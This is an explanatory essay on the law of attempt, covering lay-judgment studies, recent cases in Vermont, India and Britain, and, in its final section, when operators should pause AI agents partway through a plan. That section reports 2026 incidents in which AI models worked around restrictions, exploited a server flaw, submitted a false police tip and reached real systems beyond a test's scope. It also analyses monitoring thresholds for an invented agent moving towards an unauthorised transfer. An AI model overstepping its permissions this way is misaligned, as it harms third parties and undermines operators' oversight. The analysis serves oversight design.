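| Bought a gun for the murder | 5.73 | 1 to 3 years |

In the last of these stories, John describes his plan in a note to his brother. Someone else finds the note and tells the police, who meet John as he leaves the gun shop named in the note, carrying the gun it describes. In Jones, the English Court of Appeal treated buying a shotgun as preparation, and a court using the dangerous proximity test would very likely do the same. But 41 of the 48 respondents would have sent John to prison. Three chose liability without punishment, and only four (8%) chose no liability.

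Robinson and Darley concluded that most people are subjectivists about when liability should begin but objectivists about how severe it should be. Most people would punish someone who has begun to act on a firm intention, but they want the punishment to increase as the crime gets closer, and again if the harm happens. Almost everyone gave John a lighter sentence for taking aim than for murder, and 90% gave him a lighter sentence for missing. Only one respondent consistently gave the same sentence for the murder and its unfinished versions.

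Robinson and Darley suggested that people start with the sentence for the completed crime and reduce it for each way the case falls short, such as the absence of harm or the steps left undone. Most of these reductions were between one and two points. The model fitted the ratings fairly well, but they built it after seeing the ratings and said it needed testing on new cases.

They thought the Model Penal Code was right to start liability early, but wrong to grade most attempts as seriously as the completed crime. Murder is a poor test of the second point, because the Code makes an exception and grades attempted murder below murder. Two stories about drug smuggling are better evidence. Respondents gave an average of 7.40 to a man who smuggled cocaine, but 5.06 to a man whose suppliers had tricked him by giving him talcum powder instead.

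The study also does not show what crime the respondents thought John had committed at the gun shop, because they chose a sentence without having to call his conduct attempted murder. Their answers would fit a separate offence of preparation with a lower penalty, as Briggs proposed in New Zealand, at least as well as a rule that attempt begins early. They would not fit the English Law Commission's 2007 scheme, which gave preparation and attempt the same maximum sentence.

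### The locksmith and the safe

Three years earlier, the same researchers had come close to the opposite conclusion about where liability should begin. Robinson and Darley (1995), in *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, described a locksmith who decides to steal valuable coins from a safe he once worked on. They wrote versions of the story to match different legal tests, and members of the public rated each version on the same scale. The last column below combines people who chose no liability with those who chose liability but no punishment.

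| How far the locksmith got | Test the story was meant to satisfy | Average rating | Would not punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided to steal the coins | None | 1.46 | 77% |
| Went back to check that the safe was there | Substantial step | 1.54 | 73% |
| Made a special tool to open it | Unequivocality | 1.81 | 65% |
| Told a friend his plan and drove towards the shop | Probable desistance | 1.88 | 62% |
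| Began to crack the safe | Dangerous proximity | 5.35 | 0% |
| Took the coins home | Completed theft | 6.12 | 0% |

The ratings hardly changed until the locksmith was at work on the safe, then jumped from less than two weeks in prison to nearly two years. Robinson and Darley concluded that the law should return to the dangerous proximity test if it was to follow public opinion. Legislatures could still let the police step in earlier, and perhaps create a minor offence of preparing to commit a crime.

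People would punish a man for buying a gun but not for making a tool to open a safe, perhaps because they want liability to begin earlier for murder than for theft, as Holmes suggested in 1897. The evidence was also stronger against John, whose purchase matched his written plan. A locksmith could have many innocent reasons for going back to look at a safe, so his visit arguably does not corroborate his purpose strongly enough to satisfy the Code's test. Neither study varied the crime and the strength of the evidence separately, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

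The jump in the locksmith's ratings is also less informative than it looks. Between driving to the shop and cracking the safe, he presumably broke in, which is a separate crime. Respondents may have been punishing the break-in, and might have given the higher ratings as soon as he forced the door. The sample was probably small too, since all the study's percentages fit a group of 26 people.

In the locksmith case, 23% of respondents would have punished him just for deciding to steal. Robinson and Darley pointed out that readers of their stories knew exactly what he intended, which a jury could hardly know about someone who had done nothing. The same is true of John at the gun shop. These ratings show how people judge early conduct when they are certain of the intention, and may well overstate how readily people would convict on real evidence.

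The book also bears on the argument that drawing the line late protects people who change their minds. When the locksmith was about to open the safe but gave up out of pity for the owner, 85% of respondents would not have punished him. Even when he stopped because he saw a policeman, 65% would not have punished him, although both the common law and the Model Penal Code deny him a defence. These respondents might also have been more lenient than the jury that convicted Taylor, who blew out his match beside the haystack because people were watching. Their answers suggest that people can accept liability at a fairly early stage and still want to spare those who stop.

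In another experiment in the book, a wife puts poison in her husband's breakfast, meaning to kill him. Respondents gave her a heavier sentence when he was more likely to eat it and when the dose could do more harm, although her intention was the same in every version. None of them chose "no liability", even when the risk was slight and the poison could cause only stomach cramps. The factors in Holmes's test therefore affected how much punishment people wanted, but not whether they thought she was guilty. This supports the researchers' later view that people judge guilt and punishment separately.

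Lay people may be unwilling to convict when an attempt poses too little danger. Robinson and Darley cite an experiment by Norman Finkel and colleagues on impossible crimes, in which participants seldom convicted someone who had tried to kill an enemy by sticking pins into a wax figure.

### Giving lay people the law as well as the facts

Unlike jurors, these respondents did not have to apply a legal test. In *Attempted Justice* (2019), Sood reported three experiments in which lay people judged a case under either the proximity test or the substantial step test. American lawyers expect the substantial step test to produce more convictions, because the Code's drafters wrote it to broaden liability.

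In the first experiment, Sood gave each participant one of three cases, which pointed towards innocence, was ambiguous or pointed towards guilt, to see whether the choice of test made more difference on some facts than on others. In the second, she used real jury instructions and varied whether the defendant was accused of attempting terrorism, arson or trespass. In the third, which had two parts, she used names such as Michael and Mohamed to make the defendant seem Christian or Muslim. A control group read about a defendant whose religion was not implied.

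Contrary to what lawyers expect, the proximity test led to more convictions than the substantial step test. It also seemed more open to bias. The defendant's implied religion and the type of crime affected the verdicts, making people harsher towards some defendants and more lenient towards others.

Sood introduces her question with the case of Rizzo, whom a jury convicted even though New York uses a proximity test. The conviction is weak support for her finding, because the trial judge did not give the jurors the test in the form the appeal court later used. The experiments are much better evidence because they compare the two tests directly.

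### Why a stricter test might convict more people

Sood suggests that the language of proximity may itself make a crime seem near. Psychologists call this anchoring, where an initial idea pulls later judgements towards it. A juror asked whether the defendant came close to committing arson starts by thinking about closeness, and may then find it in the facts. Describing a crime as near may also create a sense of threat, which could activate stereotypes about dangerous people.

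A simpler explanation is that "substantial" sounds demanding. To a lawyer, a step as modest as inspecting the scene can be substantial if it strongly corroborates the person's purpose, but a juror who knows only the word's ordinary meaning may expect something large. On this view, "substantial" discourages jurors from convicting, rather than proximity encouraging them to. The English phrase "more than merely preparatory" mentions neither closeness nor size, so testing it in the same way would help.

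The simpler explanation does not account for the bias, however. Sood points to people's tendency to mix up the two elements of an attempt. They judge the act in light of what they think the defendant intended, so a stereotype that makes a criminal intention seem likely can also make the conduct seem sufficient. McQuirter's case shows how serious this can be, since the jury could consider race when deciding what he intended. The bias is also a problem for Robinson and Darley's argument that the law should follow public opinion, because people's shared judgement about a suspicious-looking person may reflect prejudice. Robinson and Darley make the argument because people are more willing to obey a law they respect, and tend to assume that the law already matches their own sense of justice.

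*Criminal Stereotypes of Muslim and Arab Americans*, by Avery, Oh and colleagues, examines whether the effect of stereotypes on jurors depends on how strong the proof must be for a conviction. This matters for attempt, where the facts are often ambiguous, but the paper does not test Sood's finding about the wording of the two tests.

### Jurors, judges and possible remedies

Even if jurors convict more readily under the proximity test, defendants may be better off with it overall, because judges can overrule a jury, as they did for Rizzo and Lendof-Gonzalez. If Sood is right, the test protects defendants mainly through judges. That protection does little for someone who spends months in prison before winning an appeal, or who cannot afford one.

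The result could also affect guilty pleas, which defence lawyers and prosecutors negotiate partly by predicting what a jury would do. If both sides wrongly believe that jurors will apply the proximity test strictly, they may misjudge the risk of a trial.

Sood proposes that judges give "comparative" instructions, which would show jurors where one test's line falls relative to another's. Jurors in a state that uses the proximity test could then learn that the legislature had chosen the later of two possible lines. Sood also proposes that jurors answer specific questions in their verdict instead of just finding the defendant guilty or not guilty. Separate questions about intention and conduct might keep a strong impression of one from deciding jurors' view of the other. The separation could never be complete, though, because jurors need to know what someone was trying to do before they can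 judge how far that person had got.

She also wants legislatures to reconsider how they write the tests. The Model Penal Code's list of examples might help, since a juror who hears that searching for a victim can be a substantial step is less likely to think that only a dramatic act counts.

It is too early to rewrite the law based on these experiments. Sood's participants judged written cases on their own, without seeing witnesses, hearing lawyers argue about what the test meant, or deliberating with other jurors, who might have corrected or reinforced a misunderstanding. She names group deliberation as a subject for further research. Her experiments and those of Robinson and Darley concern American law, so they are an uncertain guide to juries in England or New Zealand.

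### Lay judgements of the warehouse arson

If people judged the warehouse arson as they judged the locksmith, most would not punish someone for studying the building (step 2) or buying fuel and matches (step 3). Most would also not punish someone the police stopped on the road that night, before the end of step 5. Once the match is alight (step 6), nearly everyone would want a prison sentence. Neither of Robinson and Darley's studies includes anything like step 4, where the person stacks fuel inside the building and then goes home for several hours. Respondents might well punish that, if only for the trespass.

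If the person knew that a watchman slept in the warehouse, John's case would be a better comparison. Most people might then punish even the purchase of the fuel, if they were certain what the fuel was for.

At step 4, a judge would probably regard the stacked fuel as a substantial step but not as dangerously close to arson. If Sood's finding holds for these facts, though, jurors would be more likely to convict under the proximity test than under the substantial-step test.

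## Pressure to move the line earlier since 2018: Vermont, India and Britain

In Robinson and Darley's 1998 study, most people would have imprisoned a man who had bought a gun for a murder and written down his plan. In 2018, Vermont's Supreme Court held that someone who had done much the same had only prepared, and the state's legislature responded by creating a new crime. India's Supreme Court and the British government have since faced similar complaints that the law of attempt begins too late, in India over an assault in progress and in Britain over plans that nobody has started to carry out.

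### A diary and a shotgun in Vermont

Police arrested 18-year-old Jack Sawyer in February 2018 after a friend reported his messages about shooting people at his former school. He had bought a shotgun and ammunition, kept a diary called "Journal of an Active Shooter", and described the plan to officers. Prosecutors charged him with attempted aggravated murder, among other crimes, and a judge ordered him held without bail.

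Vermont can refuse bail to a person facing a life sentence only if the evidence of guilt is great. In State v. Sawyer (2018), the state's Supreme Court took the prosecution's evidence at its strongest and still found that it did not show an attempt. The court followed State v. Hurley, a 1906 decision that a prisoner who had obtained hacksaw blades to cut his way out of jail had not attempted to escape. To be guilty of an attempt, a person had to have begun carrying out the crime, and Sawyer had bought a gun but had not set out to use it.

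The ruling concerned only bail, but prosecutors then dropped the attempt charges. Sawyer's conduct clearly fell short of attempt under Hurley. The prisoner in that case at least had his blades in the building he meant to escape from, whereas Sawyer had a lawful gun and was not at the school.

The court left it to the legislature to change the definition of attempt. Legislators kept the general definition and created a new crime called domestic terrorism, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. It covers anyone who takes a substantial step towards committing a crime, intending to kill or seriously injure several people. As in the Model Penal Code, the step must strongly corroborate the intention. The new crime could not apply to Sawyer, who had acted before it existed.

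Someone else who did what Sawyer did might or might not be convicted under the new law. Plenty of people in Vermont buy shotguns, so the purchase alone corroborates very little. But a jury could compare it with the diary, and a gun bought according to a written plan is much better evidence than a gun bought by someone who merely writes about violence.

Vermont also passed a law that spring that lets courts order guns removed from a person who poses an extreme risk. Such an order addresses the immediate danger without requiring a judge to decide whether the person has committed a crime. But it cannot keep the person in custody, and somebody determined to kill may find another weapon.

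### An interrupted assault in India

The Indian case began with a mother's complaint that two men had promised to take her daughter, a minor, home on their motorcycle. According to the allegations summarised in Chief Justice Surya Kant's judgment *In Re* (2026), the men stopped near a culvert, dragged the girl towards it and sexually assaulted her, then fled when her screams brought two witnesses. A trial judge in Kasganj, in the state of Uttar Pradesh, summoned the men on a charge of attempted rape.

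On 17 March 2025 a judge of the Allahabad High Court held that the alleged facts amounted only to preparation for rape and substituted lesser charges. The men would still have stood trial for sexual offences. After the organisation We the Women of India wrote to it, the Supreme Court took up the case on its own initiative. It suspended parts of the ruling within days, suspended all of it in December, and set it aside on 10 February 2026.

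Kant gave two reasons. On the mother's account, the men had already decided to rape the girl and had begun to carry out that intention. The High Court had also recorded that they stopped only because the witnesses arrived.

The decision was preliminary. The Supreme Court considered only whether the allegations, if true, could support the charge, and said it was expressing no opinion on the two men's guilt. Nobody appeared for them, so the court decided the point without hearing their side.

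The decision seems right on the facts alleged, and English courts have allowed convictions for attempted rape on similar facts. But Kant's second reason is weaker than the first. The fact that witnesses interrupted the assault is evidence that the men would have continued, but it does not show how far they had got. Police also interrupted Sawyer and the payroll robbers in Rizzo, and almost everyone charged with an incomplete attempt stopped because somebody else intervened.

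### Whether "attempt starts where preparation ends" is a test

Kant took the law from a paragraph of his 2021 Supreme Court judgment in State of Madhya Pradesh v. Mahendra. According to that paragraph, preparation consists of deliberating and "devising or arranging the means or measures" the crime requires. An attempt starts immediately after preparation is complete, and is "the execution of mens rea after preparation".

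This describes the order of events but does not help a judge decide whether an act was the last of the preparation or the first of the attempt. The definition of preparation narrows the question a little, since dragging a victim out of sight is more than arranging the means to commit the offence. But a judge could still treat the dragging as preparation by counting privacy as one of the means the attacker needs.

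The wording is also old. California's Supreme Court defined preparation in almost the same words in People v. Murray (1859), in which a man had eloped with his niece and sent for a magistrate to marry them. Although little remained except the ceremony, the court held that he had only prepared for an incestuous marriage. Similar wording therefore led to an acquittal in California but supported a charge of attempt in India.

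In Mahendra, India's Supreme Court restored a man's conviction for attempting to rape two young girls. It treated luring them into a room and closing the door as the final stage of preparation, and the sexual assault that followed as the attempt. It also said his acts were reasonably close to completing the crime, which is the old proximity test.

A lower court could draw a workable rule for one crime from this example, that preparation ends once the attacker has isolated the victim and begun a sexual assault. The judge must still decide whether the attacker intended rape or a lesser assault, which no definition of preparation can settle. Sadeer's appeal in England depended partly on that question.

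A second High Court ruling soon suggested that the judgment had not given lower courts enough guidance. In July 2026, lawyers told the Supreme Court about a recent decision of the Patna High Court, in Bihar. According to the prosecution's account, as reported in Telangana Today's *Supreme Court questions Patna High Court order on attempt to rape case* (2026), the owner of a photography studio asked a young woman's father to wait outside, locked the door, touched her sexually and tried to remove her trousers, intending to rape her. She called out, her father forced the door open, and the owner fled. The Patna court held that this was not attempted rape.

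Telangana Today reports that Kant blamed such rulings on inadequate legal research and promised a detailed order on the Patna decision. He may be right about the cause, since a judge who had read the facts of Mahendra would have found a close parallel, including the closed door. If so, the real guide is the precedent's facts rather than its formula, because a judge should be able to apply a test correctly without knowing the facts of an earlier case.

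In February the Supreme Court had also asked for a committee of experts to draft guidelines on sensitivity and compassion in sexual offence cases. The guidelines may change how judges treat complainants and describe what happened to them. They are a less obvious remedy for confusion about attempt, because even a judge who sympathizes with the victim needs to know which act is the first that counts as an attempt.

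### The lone planner in Britain

On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northern England, and tried to murder ten other people. He had plainly gone beyond preparation, but the government had to consider what he could have been charged with if police had discovered his plans earlier.

Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined this in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025). Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism is guilty if they do anything to prepare for them, even writing down a plan. But an act is terrorism only if its purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and prosecutors had no evidence that this was Rudakubana's purpose.

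Ordinary criminal law also covers early plans through the crimes of conspiracy and soliciting murder, but only when more than one person is involved. Hall imagined police raiding an address and finding careful handwritten plans for a massacre, which the writer had shown to nobody. Unless the writer had gone far enough for an attempt, they could not be charged for the plan itself.

Hall recommended that the government consider a new offence for anyone who intends to kill two or more people and engages in "any conduct" to prepare for this. It would carry a maximum of life imprisonment. The government had already proposed an offence of possessing a weapon with violent intent, but Hall thought its four-year maximum was too low for someone planning to kill.

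Hall rejected the simpler option of widening the definition of terrorism. That definition also controls detention for up to 14 days before charge, searches at borders and offences of encouraging terrorism. If it included violence for its own sake, people who swapped violent war footage might risk prosecution. Vermont had used the word "terrorism" for a crime that requires no ideology, but doing so there did not bring in a system of special powers.

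In practice, other offences narrow the British gap. Hall warned that a lone planner would have to be careful to avoid committing some other serious offence. One of his examples is Kyle Davies, a 19-year-old who tried to buy a pistol and ammunition on the dark web. Davies had drawn 77 stick men to represent the victims of the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, and had listed equipment including petrol and body armour. He said he wanted the gun to kill himself. A jury convicted him of possessing firearms and ammunition with intent to endanger life, which did not require prosecutors to prove an attempted murder.

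### What the government has promised and what is law

A spokesperson said in March 2025 that the government would change the law to adopt Hall's recommendations, according to BBC News' *New law needed for Southport-type attacks, says terror watchdog*. In July, Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, promised an offence similar to the offence of preparing acts of terrorism. She said police would get the power to prevent attacks by people without a clear ideology, according to BBC News' *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*.

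The new offence would mainly add the ability to convict and imprison, so Cooper's emphasis on police powers is a little misleading. Hall could hardly think of a case in which police would lack terrorism powers against such a suspect, because they need only a reasonable suspicion of terrorism, and an obsession with massacres will often give them grounds for it. He gave the example of a crossbow found with notes about an attack and material idolising the killers at Columbine High School. The police might arrest the owner, but prosecutors could not charge the owner for that conduct.

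In May 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) listed a National Security Bill that would make it a crime to plan a mass casualty attack, with unspecified "appropriate safeguards". The offence does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. UK Parliament's similarly named *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026) did become an Act that year, but it deals with bodies involved in threats from foreign powers.

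### The case against stretching attempt

A court or legislature that wants earlier convictions can give "attempt" a broader meaning without creating a new crime. The Indian cases don't require any change in the law, because sexual assault is well past preparation under most tests courts have used. Broadening "attempt" is a poor solution for Sawyer or for Hall's solitary writer.

The definition of attempt normally applies to every crime. If Vermont's judges had widened it to cover buying a shotgun for a school shooting, prosecutors could have used the new definition against someone who bought a crowbar for a burglary. Judges could try to limit the change to grave crimes, as Holmes's test allows, but they would be doing so after the defendant had acted.

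A moderate change might also fail to cover the cases that prompted it. Even under the Model Penal Code's substantial step test, the broadest in common use, it is doubtful that an undisclosed written plan would be an attempt. To convict Hall's writer of attempted murder, a court would have to say that a person can try to kill people by writing in a notebook. The English Law Commission noticed this labelling problem in 2007, when it proposed a crime of criminal preparation.

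### The case against a separate preparation offence

A preparation offence avoids the false label and can be limited to the harms that legislators choose. But the weakness of Hall's version is that "any conduct" is enough, so the conduct need not be evidence of the person's intention. Buying a bus ticket would be enough if the prosecution proved that it was part of a plan to kill two people.

Hall recognised the danger, writing that such offences "hand major power to the authorities", who must judge a person's build-up behaviour fairly and not make "terrible mistakes" about their true intentions. He also observed that many young people share violent images and make dreadful boasts online, but only a tiny fraction act on them. He thought the need to prove a terrorist purpose was some safeguard against the terrorism offence convicting too widely. His own proposal replaces that requirement with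 an intention to kill at least two people, and a violent fantasy can easily look like such an intention.

Many people already attract suspicion. Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, received 469 referrals in the year to March 2025 for a fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks and no other ideology. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the quarterly figure rose from 82 to 279 at the end of that year. The Southport case was in the news during those months, so some of the rise may reflect teachers' anxiety rather than an increase in the number of dangerous teenagers. If very few of the people referred would ever attack anyone, even fairly accurate judgements of their intentions would produce many mistakes.

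The proposal also does little for people who change their minds. A teenager who plans a shooting one evening and burns the notebook the next morning would already have committed a crime punishable by life imprisonment. Hall did not recommend a defence of abandonment. Without one, someone frightened by their own plan has a reason not to tell a parent or a doctor.

Supporters can answer that conspiracy law already works this way. Two people who agree to carry out a massacre are guilty before either buys a weapon, and one determined killer is no less dangerous to the victims. This argument is serious, but the cases are not quite alike. An agreement is an act towards another person. It makes the plan harder to drop and leaves a witness to what was agreed, whereas a private notebook may record a decision or a fantasy.

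The life maximum is harder to defend, because it allows a judge to punish the first act of preparation as severely as a shot that misses. Robinson and Darley's respondents would have given the man at the gun shop a far lighter sentence than a man who shot and missed. Hall wanted sentences long enough to disrupt dangerous people. That is a reason to hold someone for what they may do later, but a much weaker reason to think they deserve that much punishment for what they have done.

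Vermont's crime avoids some of these problems. It is a separate offence, limited to violence against several people, and it requires a step that strongly corroborates the intention. Britain could use the same requirement as one of its promised safeguards. Someone who wrote a plan and told no one about it would then go unpunished until they did something that confirmed their intention, such as buying a weapon named in the plan. The police might have to watch that person for some time, and could lose track of them. That is a real risk, but a jury is also most likely to misjudge a person's intentions when they have only written something down.

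The solutions give very different results in the warehouse arson. If the building is empty, neither Hall's offence nor Vermont's applies, and the ordinary law of attempt decides the case. Suppose two watchmen sleep there and the person intends to kill them. Under Hall's proposal, the person would be guilty at step 2, when they study the building, or at step 1 if they wrote the plan down. Under Vermont's law, buying the fuel and matches at step 3 might be enough if the purchase matched a detailed plan, and stacking the fuel inside at step 4 almost certainly would be. Under the Mahendra formula, a judge could call the stacked fuel either the end of the preparation or the start of the attempt.

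## Which test fits stopping an AI system partway through a plan

Police who suspect someone of planning a crime alone have to choose when to step in. Companies that run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, face a similar choice. If an agent starts working towards something nobody authorised, its operator can stop it early with little evidence, or wait and risk being too late.

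Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that algorithms cannot commit crimes because they are not legal persons. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that the law does not regard them as able to act or to have a guilty mind. An AI system's operator can therefore use the tests for attempt only to decide when to intervene. The operator's position is closer to that of a constable deciding whether to make an arrest than to that of a court deciding whether to convict.

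### Writing on intention and crime by algorithms

Ashton wanted a definition of intention that courts and programmers could apply to a machine. Under this definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action could cause the result, and either aims at the result or passed over another action that was less likely to cause it.

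An observer can infer an aim from the choice to pass over a safer action. Ashton thinks courts already infer aims this way when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But if an operator used such choices as an alarm, it would go off constantly, because almost any useful action carries more risk than doing nothing. Ashton concedes that a self-driving car built to minimise bad outcomes might never leave the garage.

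Ashton quotes the English Act of 1981 on attempt and concludes that a plan is not enough, because the agent must have carried out some of it. Ashton's definitions did not require saying how much, which is what an operator needs to know. A later passage seems to contradict the conclusion that a plan is not enough. Ashton suggests there that an algorithm with a fixed policy, a settled rule for what to do in each situation, is arguably committed to its future acts, so if those acts would be illegal, an attempt has already happened. Taken literally, this would make a payments program guilty of attempt on the day its owner switched it on, if there was any situation in which it would steal. That is a good reason to test a system before using it, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to interrupt a task.

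Krook mainly asks who should be held responsible after a crime. He describes agents that hire people online for jobs the agents cannot do themselves, as already happens on a platform called RentAHuman, where one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. If an agent hired people for parts of a crime, the workers might not know about the plan, and perhaps nobody would be guilty. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Such rules would give companies a reason to stop their agents in time, but would not define the point at which they should do so.

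### Agents that went too far in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that show what operators have to catch. Claude, the company's AI model, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

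The submitted forms most closely resemble the cases on attempt. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one version of Claude was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police first learned of the tip when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

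An instruction to stop just before submission draws the line at the last act. The agent may do all the preparation but not make the final click. If it doesn't stop there by itself, nobody will have a later chance to stop it.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Persistence is useful evidence for an operator because an agent that opens a file may just be doing its job, but one that looks for another way in after being refused access probably needs checking.

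Some incidents during cybersecurity tests were more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

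A person who did the same might have a defence. Ashton discusses Taaffe, an English case in which a man carried cannabis into the country believing it was currency. He was not guilty of attempting to import a prohibited substance, because courts judge such a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be. Similarly, a model that mistook a real company's computers for part of an exercise would not intend to break into a real company. Its mistake would matter at a trial for attempt, but the company needs protection whatever the model believed. An agent's intention matters to an operator mainly as evidence of what the agent will do next.

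### A payments agent

Neither Ashton nor Krook applies the rival tests to an agent's successive steps, so the following example is invented and the answers are original estimates. A company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent may pay only approved invoices. One day it moves towards sending $100,000 to an account that has no connection with any invoice. The agent:

1. proposes the transfer in its reasoning text, which is what it writes while working out what to do;
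2. reads the company's payment rules;
3. looks for credentials that would let it make the transfer;
4. adds the account as a new payee;
5. drafts the transfer;
6. schedules it;
7. releases it.

The operator can read the reasoning text and the action log, the record of what the agent did.

| Test | Where an attempt would begin | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last act | Step 7 | Whether the agent has anything left to do |
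| Proximity | Step 6, perhaps step 5 | How much remains before the money goes |
| Dangerous proximity | Step 5, or step 4 if the rest takes seconds | The sum, the chance of completion and the nearness of the loss |
| Unequivocality | Step 5 at the earliest, perhaps never | Whether the action log alone reveals the purpose |
| Substantial step | Step 4, or step 3 after a refusal | Whether the conduct strongly supports the other evidence |
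| More than merely preparatory | Step 5 or 6 | Whether the agent is carrying out the plan or getting ready |
| Indispensable element | Step 4 | Whether the agent has both credentials and a payee |
| Probable desistance | Unknown without measurement | How often agents at that step go on to finish |
| Abnormal step | Step 3 or 4 | What a properly working agent would never do |
| Slight acts | Step 2 | How clearly the reasoning text states the plan |

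An operator who used the last-act test would usually be trying to recover money it had already lost. It can also be hard to tell which act is the last. If the payment system sends scheduled transfers automatically, the agent has nothing left to do after step 6, like an arsonist who leaves a lighted candle in the fuel and goes home. If the agent hires a freelancer to release the transfer, as Krook imagines, its last act is the message to the freelancer. New York's judges might still call that message preparation, as they did in Lendof-Gonzalez, but the operator should not wait any longer, because it may not be able to stop the freelancer.

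Under the proximity test and the English test, adding a payee looks like setting up, as Robinson did when he faked a robbery before making any claim. Drafting or scheduling the transfer looks more like carrying out the plan. A judge can draw that distinction after weeks of argument, but an operator has to describe in advance where setting up ends, precisely enough for software or a busy employee to recognise it. The phrase "more than merely preparatory" gives very little guidance for doing so.

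An operator who relied on the unequivocality test alone could miss a transfer that looked normal. The equivalent of Turner's silent film here is only the action log, and the agent's ordinary work is adding payees and sending money. Even step 7 could look like a routine payment to a viewer who didn't know which invoices the company had approved. The test does protect an agent that considers a bad idea in its reasoning text and then rejects it.

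The substantial step test suits an operator better. It concerns what the agent has already done, which the log records, and it lets the operator use the agent's reasoning text if the conduct supports it. Reading the rules at step 2 supports that text very little, since a careful agent reads them to follow them. At step 3, opening its own credentials proves nothing, but searching other employees' files after a refusal is strong evidence. At step 4, a new payee without an invoice closely matches the transfer the agent proposed at step 1.

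An operator could also follow the Model Penal Code's use of examples by listing actions that always lead to a check, such as using someone else's credentials or adding a payee without an invoice. The list could never be complete, because the agent might skip step 4 and change an existing supplier's bank details instead. Actions not on the list would therefore have to count too, as they do under the Code.

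The philosophers disagree just as widely. Yaffe might say the agent is trying to make the transfer by step 2, if it can have an intention at all, while Alexander and Ferzan would not find an attempt until step 7. Brink's decision tree, which treats an attempt as becoming more complete by degrees, may be the most useful model. Unlike a court, an operator can also respond by degrees, first watching the agent more closely, then pausing it, and shutting it down only if necessary.

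Dangerous proximity also fits intervention better than it fits conviction. An operator has to weigh much the same factors as Holmes did, namely the gravity of the harm, its probability and its nearness. The objections to convicting earlier for graver crimes don't apply to pausing an agent, because a pause isn't a punishment and the operator has no duty to tell the agent in advance what will trigger one.

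### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the agent will complete the transfer if nobody intervenes, *H* the harm if it does, and *C* the cost of pausing it. If a pause would certainly prevent the transfer, it is better than never intervening when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

If the harm is $100,000 and a pause costs $200 in staff time and delay, the threshold is 200 / 100,000, or 0.2%. If the only option is a permanent shutdown costing $20,000, the threshold rises to 20%. Evidence that easily justifies a pause can therefore fall far short of justifying a shutdown.

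Invented probabilities show how the thresholds relate to the steps.

| Last step completed | Chance that the agent finishes | Expected loss | Worth a $200 pause? | Worth a $20,000 shutdown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | $100 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.1% | $100 | No | No |
| 3 | 2% | $2,000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 15% | $15,000 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 60% | $60,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 90% | $90,000 | Yes | Yes |

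The threshold shows when a pause is better than doing nothing, but the best time to pause is the latest moment at which it will still work. On these figures, if an agent reached step 3 in 1,000 cases, 20 would end in a transfer, for a total loss of $2 million. Pausing all 1,000 at step 3 would cost $200,000. If the operator waits, only about 133 will reach step 4, where 15% go on to a transfer. Pausing those 133 would cost about $27,000 and prevent the same 20 transfers, provided that no agent could make the transfer without step 4.

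How late that is depends on speed. Suppose steps 5 to 7 take two seconds and a human review takes ten minutes. If the review starts when the agent begins drafting the transfer, and the agent keeps working, the money will be gone almost ten minutes before the review ends. A person also couldn't reliably notice the draft and stop the agent within two seconds. So if a person has to trigger the pause, it must come by step 4, before the agent starts drafting.

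An automatic block is an exception, because software can react within two seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system for the company's own tests that blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A payments company could similarly hold every large transfer at step 7 until someone approves it.

Speed also changes the results of some legal tests. The robbers in Harper had perhaps 90 minutes to wait for their victims, and the Ninth Circuit thought that too long for an attempt. An agent that has added a payee may be two seconds from the loss, but it has as many steps left as a slower agent would. Step 4 is therefore very near the loss under a test that measures time, but not under one that counts the remaining steps. The substantial step test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how quickly the agent could finish.

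On the invented figures, a shutdown is not justified until step 5, when no person could act in time. But the operator can pause the agent at step 4 and use the ten minutes to decide whether to shut it down, much as the police can make an arrest before prosecutors choose a charge. That decision should also take account of harm the agent might do on later tasks.

One assumption in the formula that can fail is that the cost of a pause stays the same however many there are. A thousand pauses a day, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. At the 0.2% threshold, only one pause in 500 would prevent a transfer, and reviewers who saw 499 harmless cases for every bad one might start approving everything.

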